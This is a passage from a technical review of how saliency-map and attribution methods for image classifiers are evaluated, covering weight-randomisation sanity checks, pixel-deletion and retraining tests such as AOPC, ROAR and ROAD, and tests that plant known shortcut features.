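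The two-pixel network shows that their argument leaves out the effect of the propagation rule. Both hidden units respond to both pixels, so neither pixel is irrelevant to the lower layer. When the output weights changed from (1, −1) to (1, 1), the pixels' shares of the relevance barely changed under the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, but under LRP-0 all the relevance moved from x2 to x1. The lower layer therefore doesn't force the maps before and after the change to be so similar.

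Their argument also doesn't apply to the maps in *Playing the Network Backward* that still resembled the originals when every layer was random, because no trained lower layer was left to preserve anything. The paper concludes that "the map-level failure stands". It also checked image by image whether a larger change in the calculation behind a map went with a larger change in the map. The two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

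Binder and colleagues suggest that randomising from the input upwards might be a better test, because it destroys the strong activations first. When Hedström and colleagues tried this, SSIM fell faster for every method and the differences between them shrank. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and from LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

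Sixt and colleagues' criticism still applies to those methods despite this result. If the lower layers determine the pattern of a map, randomising them should change the map even if it ignores the upper layers. A bottom-up test therefore can't detect that problem. The experimenter still has to randomise from the top or compare maps for different classes.

### The task, the image and the signs

A trained and a random network may also give similar maps because both maps are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a random network can reasonably respond to the digit, and a trained network should. In that case, similar maps are weak evidence about the attribution method.

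They describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the maps. Their remedy is to consider several tasks to which an image x could belong and average the differences:

effect on the map = Σₜ P(task t | x) × (map from the network trained on t − map from a random network)

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which the trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, a network had to recognise MNIST digits whose bottom half was missing. Its Guided Backpropagation maps of ordinary digits differed clearly from a random network's. In another, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these images to an accuracy of about 0.77. Its plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps then highlighted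 only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs.

These examples show that a failure on MNIST or ImageNet doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights everywhere. But the evidence is sample maps without similarity scores, and finding the right object is easier than showing why the network chose one class over another. The fine-tuned network may filter out baboons in its middle layers, so a map could omit them without reflecting the output layer. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the corrected test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

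The image can also enter a map directly, through multiplication. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without its last step, which multiplies the result by the difference between the image and the baseline. On Inception, leaving out this step nearly halved the SSIM between maps from the original and randomised models. From the third randomised layer on, the picture was still visible in maps made with the multiplication, but maps made without it looked random.

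For BERT, a language model trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, both versions changed after randomisation. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, so the word scores retain little of the input's own pattern. The same method can therefore appear to fail the test on images and pass it on text.

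Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. The comparison is useful, but the two versions measure different things. Without the multiplier, Integrated Gradients gives a pixel's average sensitivity along the path instead of its contribution. A pixel that equals its baseline contributes nothing in any network, so any correct contribution map should give it 0.

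Discarding the signs of the scores can also make maps look alike. If the output weights of the two-pixel network change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), the score changes from 2 to −2 and the gradient from (0, 2) to (0, −2). The pixel that counted for the class now counts against it, but without signs both maps are (0, 2). Binder and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Taly's reply to the original tests, in which Integrated Gradients passes the cumulative test once the signs are kept.

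Scaling also affects the results. The original experiments scaled the maps by their extreme values, so a single pixel with an extreme value could make the rest of a map look almost blank. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value, which depends on all the pixels. Hedström and colleagues do the same.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two new versions of the weight test. The smoothed version reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. It adds random noise to 50 copies of an image, averages the resulting maps for each network, trained and randomised, and computes the SSIM between the two averages. They also tried 300 copies, but the results changed little beyond 50.

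Smoothing raised the similarity for gradient methods, so they scored worse on the test. Guided Backpropagation and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore improved the gradient methods' scores, as Binder and colleagues predicted, but removing it narrowed the gap by only about a tenth. A test on smoothed maps also doesn't represent unsmoothed gradient maps, whose noise is a real drawback for anyone who plans to use them.

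The other version does without a similarity measure. It computes one map from the trained network and one from a fully randomised network, and measures how much more complex the second is. To find a map's complexity, a program sorts its scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram:

complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i

test result = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

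For example, a map of four pixels with the scores (0, 0, 0, 1) puts three pixels in one bin and one in another, so its complexity is 0.56. If the randomised map is (0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9), each pixel has its own bin and the complexity is 1.39. The test result is about 1.5. A method that outputs random noise already has high complexity, so randomising the model barely raises it.

The new test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing one of the best-known findings. It also ranked random maps lower than the original test did, though in some experiments they still scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the epsilon rule. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

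The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. A histogram shows how often each score occurs but not where. If the map changes from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 0), it highlights a different pixel, but its histogram and complexity stay the same, so the test result is 0. A method that responds strongly to the weights by moving its highlights could therefore do badly on the test.

Hedström and colleagues also assessed the tests. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the images or the network, and different results after large ones. They scored each test on this from 0 to 1 for 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of attribution methods. In every combination, at least one of the new tests beat the original, though once only by 0.651 to 0.650. The highest score for any test was 0.74. The improvement is modest, and none of the tests is reliable enough to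 rank attribution methods whose results are close.

### When the similarity measure decides the verdict

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps before and after complete randomisation for 28 medical images. For the model's built-in map, cosine similarity and the overlap of the top patches had given opposite verdicts. The same happened with other methods:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
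|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, Integrated Gradients changed most and RISE hardly changed. Two unrelated rankings would have an overlap of about 0.10. RISE's overlap was at about this level, while Integrated Gradients kept more than twice as many of its top patches as expected by chance. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method by all its measures, but the rank correlations and overlaps in its table contradict this.

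RISE probably has such a high cosine similarity because each of its scores includes the model's average output. For example, adding 10 to every score in the maps (1, 2) and (2, 1) raises their cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.996 without changing the order of the pixels in either map. This shared amount doesn't affect rank correlation or overlap.

Comparing maps by rank can also mislead, because tiny differences in score can produce a completely different order. The RISE maps used only 128 random masks for 196 patches, so much of their ranking may be sampling noise. Two maps of the same trained network, made with different masks, might differ almost as much as maps from the trained and randomised networks. Repeating the map on the trained network with new masks would show how much of the change is due to the weights.

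The measures in the original tests conflict in the same way. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to nearly zero as soon as they randomised the last layer, with or without the multiplier, while SSIM stayed high for the version with the multiplier. A report that a method passed or failed means little unless it specifies the measure and whether the scores kept their signs.

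### Random networks as a null hypothesis

The heatmaps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. To get more than a yes-or-no answer from the test, researchers need to know how large a difference is meaningful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating random networks as a null hypothesis, the "nothing to find" case that a statistical test tries to rule out. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Random networks are comparable to the salmon because they have learned nothing from data.

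For a heatmap, the test would begin with a specific claim. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of a photograph and receives 30% of the relevance. The steps are:

- Compute the watermark's share of the relevance in the trained network's map.
- Compute the same share for B networks of the same design with random weights.
- Count the random networks whose share is at least as large, add 1 and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value, and a small one is evidence against the null hypothesis.

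If a trained network's heatmap puts about 30% of its attribution on the watermark, and heatmaps from random networks do too, perhaps because the watermark has sharp edges, the map is no evidence that the trained network learned to use it. If each of 20 random networks gives the watermark a smaller share, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This comparison handles noise better than SSIM does. A map of pure noise would give the watermark about 5% of the relevance in every network, so it would not support the claim. The comparison also gives a sensible result on MNIST. If random networks highlight the digit as strongly as the trained one does, the map doesn't show that the network learned to use those pixels, but that doesn't imply the method is broken.

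Testing more claims requires a stricter threshold for each one, as it did with the salmon. Someone who tests ten regions of an image and applies the simplest correction, dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by ten, needs a p-value below 0.005 for each region, which takes at least 200 random networks. The result also depends on the null, the kind of network used for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block, training on shuffled labels or using a partly trained network. A network trained on shuffled labels is usually a tougher comparison than one with random weights, because it has learned something about the images.

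The paper calls beating random networks a low bar. The more fundamental problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network's behaviour equally well. For the two-pixel network, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2) and Shapley values give (0.5, 1.5). Both add up to the score and depend on the weights, so we can't use a comparison with random networks to choose between them.

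### What a pass and a fail now license

If a method fails a randomisation test, that is a good reason not to use it to study the randomised layers, as long as nothing else explains why the maps look alike before and after randomisation. The comparison should keep the signs of the attribution values where they carry meaning, and the task should be one where trained and random networks ought to give different maps. The maps should also be more alike than the intact layers would make them if the method were faithful. Many published failures don't meet these conditions. The strongest evidence against using Guided Backpropagation or LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 to tell classes apart comes instead from comparing maps for different classes in the same trained network.

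Passing a randomisation test shows only that the weights affect the map. It doesn't show which layers matter, whether the highlighted pixels affect the score, or whether a method with an SSIM of 0.1 is better than one with 0.3. If the map also supports a specific claim, such as that the model relies on a watermark, much more strongly than maps from random networks do, a developer has reason to investigate that claim, for example by removing the watermark and checking whether the prediction changes.

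## Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a heatmap correctly shows which pixels a class score depends on, removing those pixels should lower the score. A deletion test checks this on the original network rather than a randomised one. It measures how much the score relies on those pixels by replacing them, so the result also depends on the replacement the experimenter chooses.

### From a ranking to a number

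Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure that most later versions follow:

- Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their heatmap scores.
- Replace the top region with a fill, such as black, a blur or random colours, and record the class score.
- Replace the next region as well, record the score again, and continue down the ranking for L steps.
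- Average the drops in score over all the steps and then over many images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(x after k removals)], with k running from 0 to L

A high AOPC means the score fell early, so higher is better. Many newer studies instead use two measures from Petsiuk and colleagues. The *deletion* score is the area under the curve of predicted probability as pixels are removed, so lower is better. The *insertion* score is the same area as pixels are restored to an empty or blurred image, top-ranked first, so higher is better.

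On the two-pixel network, gradient times input gives (0, 2), so deletion starts with x2. With a black fill, the class score goes from 2 to 0 and stays there, for an AOPC of (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.33. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gives (1.33, 0.67), so deletion starts with x1. The score then goes 2, 1, 0, for an AOPC of 1. Gradient times input also does better on insertion, where the scores are 0, 1, 2, compared with 0, 0, 2 for the LRP rule.

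Other fills give other results. Suppose again that brightness runs from 0 to 2:

| Fill | Scores in the order from gradient times input | Scores in the order from LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Gradient times input |
| Grey (1) | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Neither |
| White (2) | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 4 | LRP |

Replacing pixels with grey changes nothing, because x2 is already grey and x1 has no effect on the network's output as long as x1 is at least as bright as x2. Replacing them with white adds evidence for the class, and the LRP order looks better only because it delays this increase. The network and both maps are the same in every row.

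### LRP against its first rivals

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with the plain gradient and with deconvolution, an older method. Deconvolution blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, as Guided Backpropagation does, but ignores which units were active. They replaced the 100 top-ranked regions of 9 × 9 pixels, which cover 15.7% of the image, with random colours. They repeated this ten times for each of 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections.

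LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of α = 2, β = −1. Deconvolution came next. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. The network had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

All five researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper, but they used LRP's earlier settings rather than tuning them for the test. A bigger limitation is that the comparison left out gradient times input, which is closely related to LRP's epsilon rule. Part of LRP's lead over the plain gradient may therefore come from multiplying by the input.

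Binder and colleagues found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation do well on deletion but badly under randomisation. These results are compatible, because hiding the main object in an image lowers the score of whichever class the network predicted. A map that outlines the object can therefore do well on deletion even if it hardly depends on the network's upper layers.

A heatmap's AOPC depends on the network as well as the attribution method. When Samek and colleagues tracked a small network through training, the AOPC of its heatmaps rose and fell broadly in line with its accuracy.

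### Damaged images

When a model's score falls on a photograph with a hundred patches of random colour, the cause may be the missing evidence, or it may be that the picture is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 13 of the 76 lost percentage points reflect missing information, and the rest were lost because the original network had not been trained on such pictures.

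Hooker and colleagues' remedy is *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the modified images and measure its accuracy. A steep fall in accuracy means the method found pixels that mattered. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting.

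The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance across the noisy copies.

### What retraining measures instead

ROAR evaluates networks that the heatmaps were not made for. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, points out that AOPC measures one particular model, while ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. If another pixel carries the same information as the highlighted one, a retrained network can use that pixel instead, and ROAR gives a poor score to a map that was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of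 the information is gone, so they remove pixels in several stages.

Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to show why retraining is necessary, but it also shows that retraining changes what the test measures. In the example, four of 16 features carry information about the label, and all 16 share a large amount of noise. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score. But a least-squares model of such data generally gives weight to the uninformative features too, because they help it cancel the shared noise. The original model relied on those features, so the early fall in accuracy correctly measured reliance, while ROAR measured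 how informative the features were.

Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a SHAP variant, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than these three and slightly better than the paper's own method, but the slight difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. If so, some of the failures that Hooker and colleagues found came from rankings that were scattered rather than wrong.

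### Holes that give the answer away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. For example, a network might be trained to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to get the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

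They describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here "image" means the image after filling, and "mask" means the pattern of removed pixels:

I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The experimenter wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information leaked by the shape of the removed regions, and the third can offset it. If every removed pixel has a special colour, the network can reconstruct the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

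Rong and colleagues hide the holes left by deleted pixels by filling each one with a value computed from its neighbours, plus a little noise. Results then depend much less on whether the experimenter removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that retraining made little difference with this fill, so their test, *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), skips it, which reduces computation by up to 99%. ROAD therefore tests the original network, which ROAR does not. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too, so agreement between versions of a test does not rule out a shared fault.

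### When a smoother fill keeps the evidence

Filling a gap from its surroundings can also put back what the test was supposed to remove. Jia and colleagues tried two fills on their four wafer-defect networks, using 198 wafer maps for each. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better:

| Network and heatmap method | Zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
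| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny went from clearly the best to almost the worst. Jia and colleagues prefer the zero fill for this task because a zero on a wafer map means "no wafer here" and removes the evidence completely, while a blur may leave a compact cluster of defects partly visible. That is a good argument for wafer maps, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where zero is black, an ordinary colour.

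With zero fill, RISE maps did better than any of these, with deletion areas between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks. RISE finds its scores by setting parts of the image to zero, as the test does, so it had an advantage. But on photographs of manufactured objects, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on three networks. In the same experiment, attention rollout matched the true outlines of the defects best but had the worst deletion area of the four standard pairings, 0.770.

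Vision transformers allow patches to be removed more cleanly, because *attention masking* excludes a patch from the attention calculation and nothing has to take its place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared attention masking with three fills on 116 test scans, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Gradient attention rollout weights the attention by the class gradient, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

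| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Scan's lowest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Replacing the deleted patches with black made all the heatmaps look about as good as a random deletion order. This black was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, far outside the range of the real scans, and the network's confidence collapsed no matter which patches were replaced. With attention masking instead, deleting patches in a random order did much less harm, and the heatmaps clearly did better than random.

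Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on how the pixels are removed. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which change places but are never more than 0.010 apart and have overlapping confidence intervals. The comparison with random changes much more, and this matters more because a hospital that tested only by replacing pixels with black could conclude that none of the maps was useful. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, so the figures may not carry over to a more accurate one.

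*Counterfactual replacement* fills the deleted area with real content, usually the matching pixels from an image of another class. The result can look much more like a natural image than a picture with a black square does. *GANMEX* uses a related idea to make the heatmaps themselves. An image generator turns the picture into a similar one of another class, which serves as the baseline. In a ROAR test on pairs of classes, these baselines did better than a baseline of zeros. But replacing part of a dog with a patch from a cat removes evidence for "dog" and adds evidence for "cat", so the result explains only why the network chose one class over the other. It also depends on which cat the experimenter picked.

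### Tests that disagree with each other

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues checked whether deletion tests give consistent results. They used one small network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. They replaced individual pixels with either the average colour or random colours, starting with either the most or the least relevant. If the map is good, removing the least relevant pixels first should leave the score nearly unchanged.

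When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and a SHAP variant did best with random colours. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last. The edge detector uses no information about the network. It did well because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that helps to recognise the object.

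The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking of methods, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, but they do little to predict which method will give the best map for a new image.

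For the SHAP variant, the AOPC values from the two orders of removal had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high value is good in one order and bad in the other, so maps that scored better on one test tended to score worse on the other. Some images probably lose their score easily whichever pixels the experimenter removes. Subtracting the result of a random order for the same image would reduce this effect. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as a warning, not as a general law.

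A larger benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs and eight networks (the convolutional ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers), using two measures related to deletion curves. One, *faithfulness correlation*, removes a random set of 224 pixels, repeats this 20 times per image, and correlates the drop in the network's score with the total heatmap score of the removed pixels. The average correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

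This is more likely a failure of the test than evidence that the methods are equally good. The 224 pixels are under half a percent of the image, so removing them can hardly change the score. With only 20 repeats, chance alone would give the correlations for single images a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the benchmark reports standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25. The other measure removes pixels in order of their scores, 448 at a time. It separated the methods a little better, but Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on a transformer called MaxViT-S. Rankings of the methods by how well their maps located the object also differed between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35. A method that does best on a convolutional network therefore needs to be tested again on a transformer.

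### Comparing with maps that ignore the model

A deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score of a *trivial control*, a map made without using the model. The usual controls are random noise, a blob in the centre of the image and an edge map. If a method doesn't score better than these, its score is not evidence that it found anything specific to the network.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, report a case in which deleting pixels in random order scored better than deleting those the heatmaps ranked highest. Their network recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.5% accuracy. They tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images, replacing deleted pixels with a blur. The areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, were 0.356 for Grad-CAM, 0.340 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.225 for the random order. On insertion, the heatmaps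 scored slightly better than the random order, with 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so plenty of evidence remains after the highlighted part is removed. That explains why the maps do no better than random ones, but not fully why they do worse. Another of their experiments suggests a reason. The network kept more than 90% accuracy through four of five levels of blur, but fell to 67% at the third level of added noise. The network tolerates blurring in one compact region, but blurring pixels scattered over the whole leaf creates a speckle that may affect it more like noise. A random map made of blobs as large as Grad-CAM's would be a fairer control.

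They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for these images. It may be, but they give this reason after seeing that the two tests disagreed, and the margin on insertion is small. The paper's summary says that the predictions rest on diseased tissue. The deletion result makes the evidence for this weaker than the summary suggests, though it does not prove that the maps are wrong.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews, where someone can use a fake picture to get a refund. They tested 17 maps, including the centre and edge controls, and set a stricter rule for passing. The 95% confidence interval for the map's AOPC minus that of a random map on the same images had to lie entirely above zero.

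Of the 17 maps, 12 beat the random one on 200 real photographs with a small AI edit, and 8 beat it on 60 fully generated images. No version of Grad-CAM beat it on either set, and neither did the centre and edge controls. RISE and occlusion beat it by the largest margins on both sets. Fewer maps may have beaten it on the generated images because generators leave traces across the whole picture and because 60 images give wider intervals.

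An earlier version of the detector labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did better than the random one on that version. The attribution methods were the same, but the detector hardly reacted to the edits, so there was little for any map to explain. Someone who tested only that version might have concluded that all the methods were useless.

The rule doesn't specify what should replace the deleted pixels. All the results for the better detector used a blur, which occlusion also used to make its maps. On the earlier detector, changing the fill from a blur to the average colour turned one family of methods' advantage into a disadvantage. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat that check on the better detector. They had the original of every edited photograph, so they could have restored the real pixels, which would be an unusually clean counterfactual.

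Occlusion passed the deletion test but was worse than the central blob at locating the edit, scoring 0.256 against the blob's 0.462 on a measure of overlap with the edited area. The edits tended to be near the centre, so a map made without using the detector could still find them. An investigator who judged the maps by overlap would have chosen the blob over occlusion.

### What a good score establishes

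A map that clearly beats a well-matched control has identified regions the network relies on, at least for that fill. This is stronger evidence than a passed randomisation test, because the experimenter changed the input and saw the output change. If the result holds for several fills, damage from the deletion is a less likely explanation.

However, the test checks only the order of the regions, not the size of their scores. Seven of the nine maps in the earlier comparison of gradient and perturbation methods rank x2 above x1, including (0, 2) from Integrated Gradients, (0.5, 1.5) from Shapley values and (1, 2) from occlusion. With a black fill, all seven produce the same sequence, 2, 0, 0, so readers can't use a deletion test to determine whether x1 deserves none of the credit or a quarter of it.

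A good score on the deletion test does not show that a heatmap explains why the model chose one of two similar classes over the other, because deleting the highlighted pixels can lower both class scores together. The test would be more sensitive to this if it recorded the gap between the top two class scores instead of only the top score.

Most published scores are averages over hundreds of images, and Tomsett and colleagues found that such averages poorly predict the quality of a single map. Someone who has to decide about one image can run the deletion test on that image instead.

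## Planting a known cause and looking for it in the map

A deletion test has no right answer to compare the heatmap with, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the model relies on. In a planted-feature test, the experimenter creates a known answer by adding a feature to the training images and confirming that the trained model relies on it, then checks whether the heatmap highlights it. Sarpong and Commey describe how Bastings and colleagues did this with text classifiers, planting giveaway words and checking whether each method ranked them near the top.

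### Confirming that the model uses the feature

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how to check. It adds a white 5 × 5 pixel square to the corner of every training picture of a car and leaves the cat pictures unchanged. The resulting model gets 98.0% of marked test images right but only 63.0% of clean ones, so it relies on the square. A second model, trained without the square, gets 86.5% of clean images and 83.5% of marked ones right. It can't have learned the shortcut, but the square still seems to affect a few of its answers, so a faithful map could give the square some relevance here too.

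Accuracy on an ordinary test set won't reveal a shortcut, because the test set usually contains the same one. Kuturin and colleagues found this with their detector of AI-generated photographs. In both the training and test sets, all the real photos had passed through one service's image processing and all the synthetic ones through a generator's. The experimenter therefore has to test the model on images where the shortcut feature is missing or no longer predicts the label.

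A model can also rely on a planted cause to different degrees. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in from 0% to 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each rate. The classifiers rely more on the block as the rate rises, so a good attribution method should give steadily less importance to the pictures' real content. This test is harder to pass than a single comparison between a model with the shortcut and one without it.

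### Why an outline around the object is a poor substitute

Many studies don't plant a cause and instead score a map by how well it matches an outline of the object. If the model uses the background, a faithful map then gets a bad score.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, tested heatmaps on 859 brain scans with tumours. They measured *lift*, the share of the map inside the tumour's outline divided by the tumour's share of the image, so chance level is 1. Grad-CAM's median lift was 3.01 for meningiomas and 1.30 for gliomas, although the two tumour types cover similar areas. The other methods they tested also did worse on gliomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, but gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the outline. The network may be using that swelling, which would lower the lift. Hiding the swelling from the network would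 test this explanation.

A map can also locate the object well while depending little on the model. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, placed its highest-scoring point inside the tumour more often than any other existing method in the comparison, but its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

Localisation scores can also disagree with each other. On everyday photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method had the highest lift, but its overlap with the object boxes was 26%, against 43% for Grad-CAM++. The objects filled 44% of the picture on average, and a diffuse map covers a large box better than a concentrated map does.

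### Artificial images and hidden shortcuts

In artificial images, the experimenter controls what separates the classes. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, put two small round lesions into every image of one class and none into the other. Only the lesions distinguished the classes, so networks that sorted 94% to 98% of new images correctly must have used them. The plain gradient located the lesions well on artificial noise and on real brain scans. Basic LRP did well on the scans but less well on the noise. Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution mostly reproduced the background.

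The gradient and basic LRP also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly in the scans. The network may have been reacting to ordinary tissue that resembled a lesion, so these marks are not necessarily errors.

Other benchmarks generate whole scenes by computer. CLEVR-XAI pairs scenes of simple solid shapes with questions about them, and FunnyBirds uses cartoon birds built from interchangeable parts. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses artificial images to measure how much importance attribution methods give to pixels with no link to the label. Generated images allow tight control but look little like the photographs on which people use heatmaps.

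Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that some attribution methods can reveal a shortcut the viewer already knows about. In real use, though, the viewer may not suspect a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation by planting a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs.

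To check whether a model relied on the planted signal, they took test images that the model did not assign to that class, added the signal and counted how many switched to the class. They considered a model to rely on the signal if more than 85% switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% did. This is more direct than comparing accuracies because it records the signal's effect on each image.

The researchers tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not LRP. When they knew what to look for, they could find the tag and the stripes in the maps, but the maps worked less well for the blur. The maps could also make a normal model appear to rely on a signal it did not use. On images without the signal, the maps could not conclusively separate shortcut models from normal ones.

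In a separate experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. People who weren't warned about the shortcut could not detect it with any of the explanations, including SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad didn't help people who knew about the shortcut either. Only an explanation that tests the model for a concept the user names helped them, and it worked only for visible signals.

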